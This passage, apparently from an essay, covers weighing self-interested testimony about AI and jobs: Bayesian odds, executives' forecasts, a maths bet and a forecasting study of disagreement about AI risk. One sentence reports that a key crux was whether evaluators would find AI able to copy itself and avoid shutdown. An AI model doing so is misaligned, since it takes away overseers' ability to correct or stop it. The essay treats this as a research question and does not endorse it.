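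Now suppose he tells her, "AI can do my job." This is a statement against interest, one that could harm the speaker. He might well keep quiet even if it were true, so say he would admit it with probability 0.3. If it were false, he would have little reason to say it, so say the probability is 0.05. If she started at even odds, they become 6 to 1, and she should now be about 86 per cent sure that AI can do the job. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because they were damaging to the person who made them.

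The same test applies to an AI executive, whose interest points the other way. All the probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Speaker | Statement | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | "AI cannot do my job" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Professional | "AI can do my job" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| AI executive | "Our AI can do that job" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
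| AI executive | "Our AI cannot do that job" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| AI executive | "Most people in that job will be out of work" | 0.5 | 0.45 | 53% |

The table's last row is low for a different reason. An executive knows her software but may know little about how employers behave. If so, she would make that forecast about as often whether or not it was true, which weakens her testimony in the same way that bias would.

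If a speaker would make a claim whether or not it was true, a listener who thought it 50 per cent likely should still think so after hearing it. Discounting a claim therefore means giving it little weight. People often go further and believe the opposite, as when they hear that a forecast is "just marketing" and wrongly conclude that AI must be weak.

The same claim from several people is weaker evidence if they all got it from one source. If five professionals separately concluded that AI could not do their job, the odds that they were right would rise to 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. But if all five were repeating one reassuring article in the trade press, their statements together would be little stronger evidence than one alone.

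When Tsimerman spoke of "cope", he was predicting the end of his own profession, so his forecast went against his own interest. He gave the interview before he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Listeners may reasonably discount his later testimony about AI a little more, but changing jobs did not make his reasons any better or worse.

It is often hard to tell which of a chief executive's statements are against their interest. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch", but reassurance can also serve a company by making strict laws less likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), leaders of the two companies took opposite positions within one week in May. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of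 AI displacing labour on a very large scale. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely, and that he had been "wrong" to expect AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. Since both companies sell much the same thing, calling either statement a sales pitch does not help readers decide which one to believe.

Altman's admission deserves some extra weight because people dislike admitting mistakes. But it also suited his new message, and anyone can check it against employment figures without trusting him.

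A speaker's fear is an even worse guide to discounting an argument than a financial stake. People accuse the frightened both of denying what AI can do and of exaggerating it, and no experiment has yet shown which way fear shifts forecasts about skilled work. A listener who does not know the direction of a bias cannot correct for it and can only be less sure of the forecast.

### People with a stake know the work

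Discounting speakers who have a stake in the outcome has a serious drawback, because they are often the people who know most. Radiologists know what their job involves besides reading scans, and staff at AI companies have used models that nobody outside has seen. Listeners who ignored everyone with a stake would be left mostly with people who understand neither the work nor the software.

This is a good reason not to ignore such people, but we can still discount what they say. A neutral bystander who is only guessing would be equally likely to say "AI cannot do that job" whether or not it was true, so his opinion would not change the probability. The professional's biased but informed opinion moved it to 60 per cent. Someone who knows the work and has less at stake, such as a recently retired lawyer, would be a better source than either, although pride in the profession may bias her too.

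Knowing a job also doesn't make someone an expert on how fast AI will improve. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that mathematicians are tempted to "comment on current capabilities without trying to understand the trajectory". He describes the same error as Tsimerman but doesn't offer a motive for it, which makes his claim easier to check. Experience can mislead people even about AI's current abilities, as it did the programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

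People who build AI have their own blind spots. In Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), the entrepreneur Mark Pincus describes them as "so close to it" that they "lose perspective". Axios points out that the same could be true of Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun objects that AI leaders are experts in the wrong subject. Business Today (2026) reports that he told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio "or me" about jobs, and to ask economists instead. Including himself makes the advice more convincing. About two weeks later he gave Axios his own view on jobs, saying that AI would not eliminate 20 per cent of them, though he could fairly reply that many economists agree.

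How far to trust a speaker depends on the claim. A solicitor is a good witness on what clients ask her for and a poor one on what models will do in three years, while the reverse is true of an AI executive. Neither has much special knowledge of how the whole labour market will respond.

### Settling disputes without guessing at motives

A dated forecast makes the speaker's motive matter less, because people can eventually check it. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, believes AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May. Whatever Microsoft stands to gain, people will be able to check his forecast by November 2027.

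A sceptic can also say in advance what AI would have to do to change his mind. The mathematician Daniel Litt did this in March 2025 when he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. By March 2030, AI would have to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing each. Litt would be the judge. He offered odds of three to one, which made sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25 per cent chance of succeeding.

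Each man had bet on the outcome that suited his line of work. Then in February 2026 Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He was watching AI improve on problems that mathematicians had set for it. In one test, First Proof, AI at least partly solved as many as eight of ten problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Litt also judges the bet, which is a flaw because he has money and professional pride at stake. But his admission went against both interests, so it is better evidence than a confident prediction from either man.

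Enthusiasts can name a failure that would change their minds. For example, someone who sells a drafting tool to law firms might say he would admit to overselling it if fewer than half of his customers still used it after two years.

Opponents can also work together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The researchers found the 11 concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, through the effective altruism movement and staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31.

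The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was probably not the cause, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields of mental work. They differed over what would follow and how quickly. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

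The researchers also asked both groups for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the groups expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. AI's economic effects in the next few years were not a strong crux for either side. Naming a test works well when people disagree about what AI can do, as Litt and Besiroglu did, but much less well when they disagree only about the consequences, as many people now do about jobs.

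The institute suggests that something other than reasoning, such as motivated thinking, may have kept the groups apart, but its study could not test this. A reader commenting on the institute's summary suggested that AI safety researchers are prone to bias because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. But they would also be in danger along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to hope they are wrong. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast without making claims about their motives, and finds that they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

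A joint study of skilled work could start with an easier question than extinction. A translators' association and a software company could choose a hundred contracts together, agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error, and have lawyers mark the translations without knowing which ones a person had done. Neither side would need to trust the other's motives, though they would still have to argue about what agencies would do with the result.
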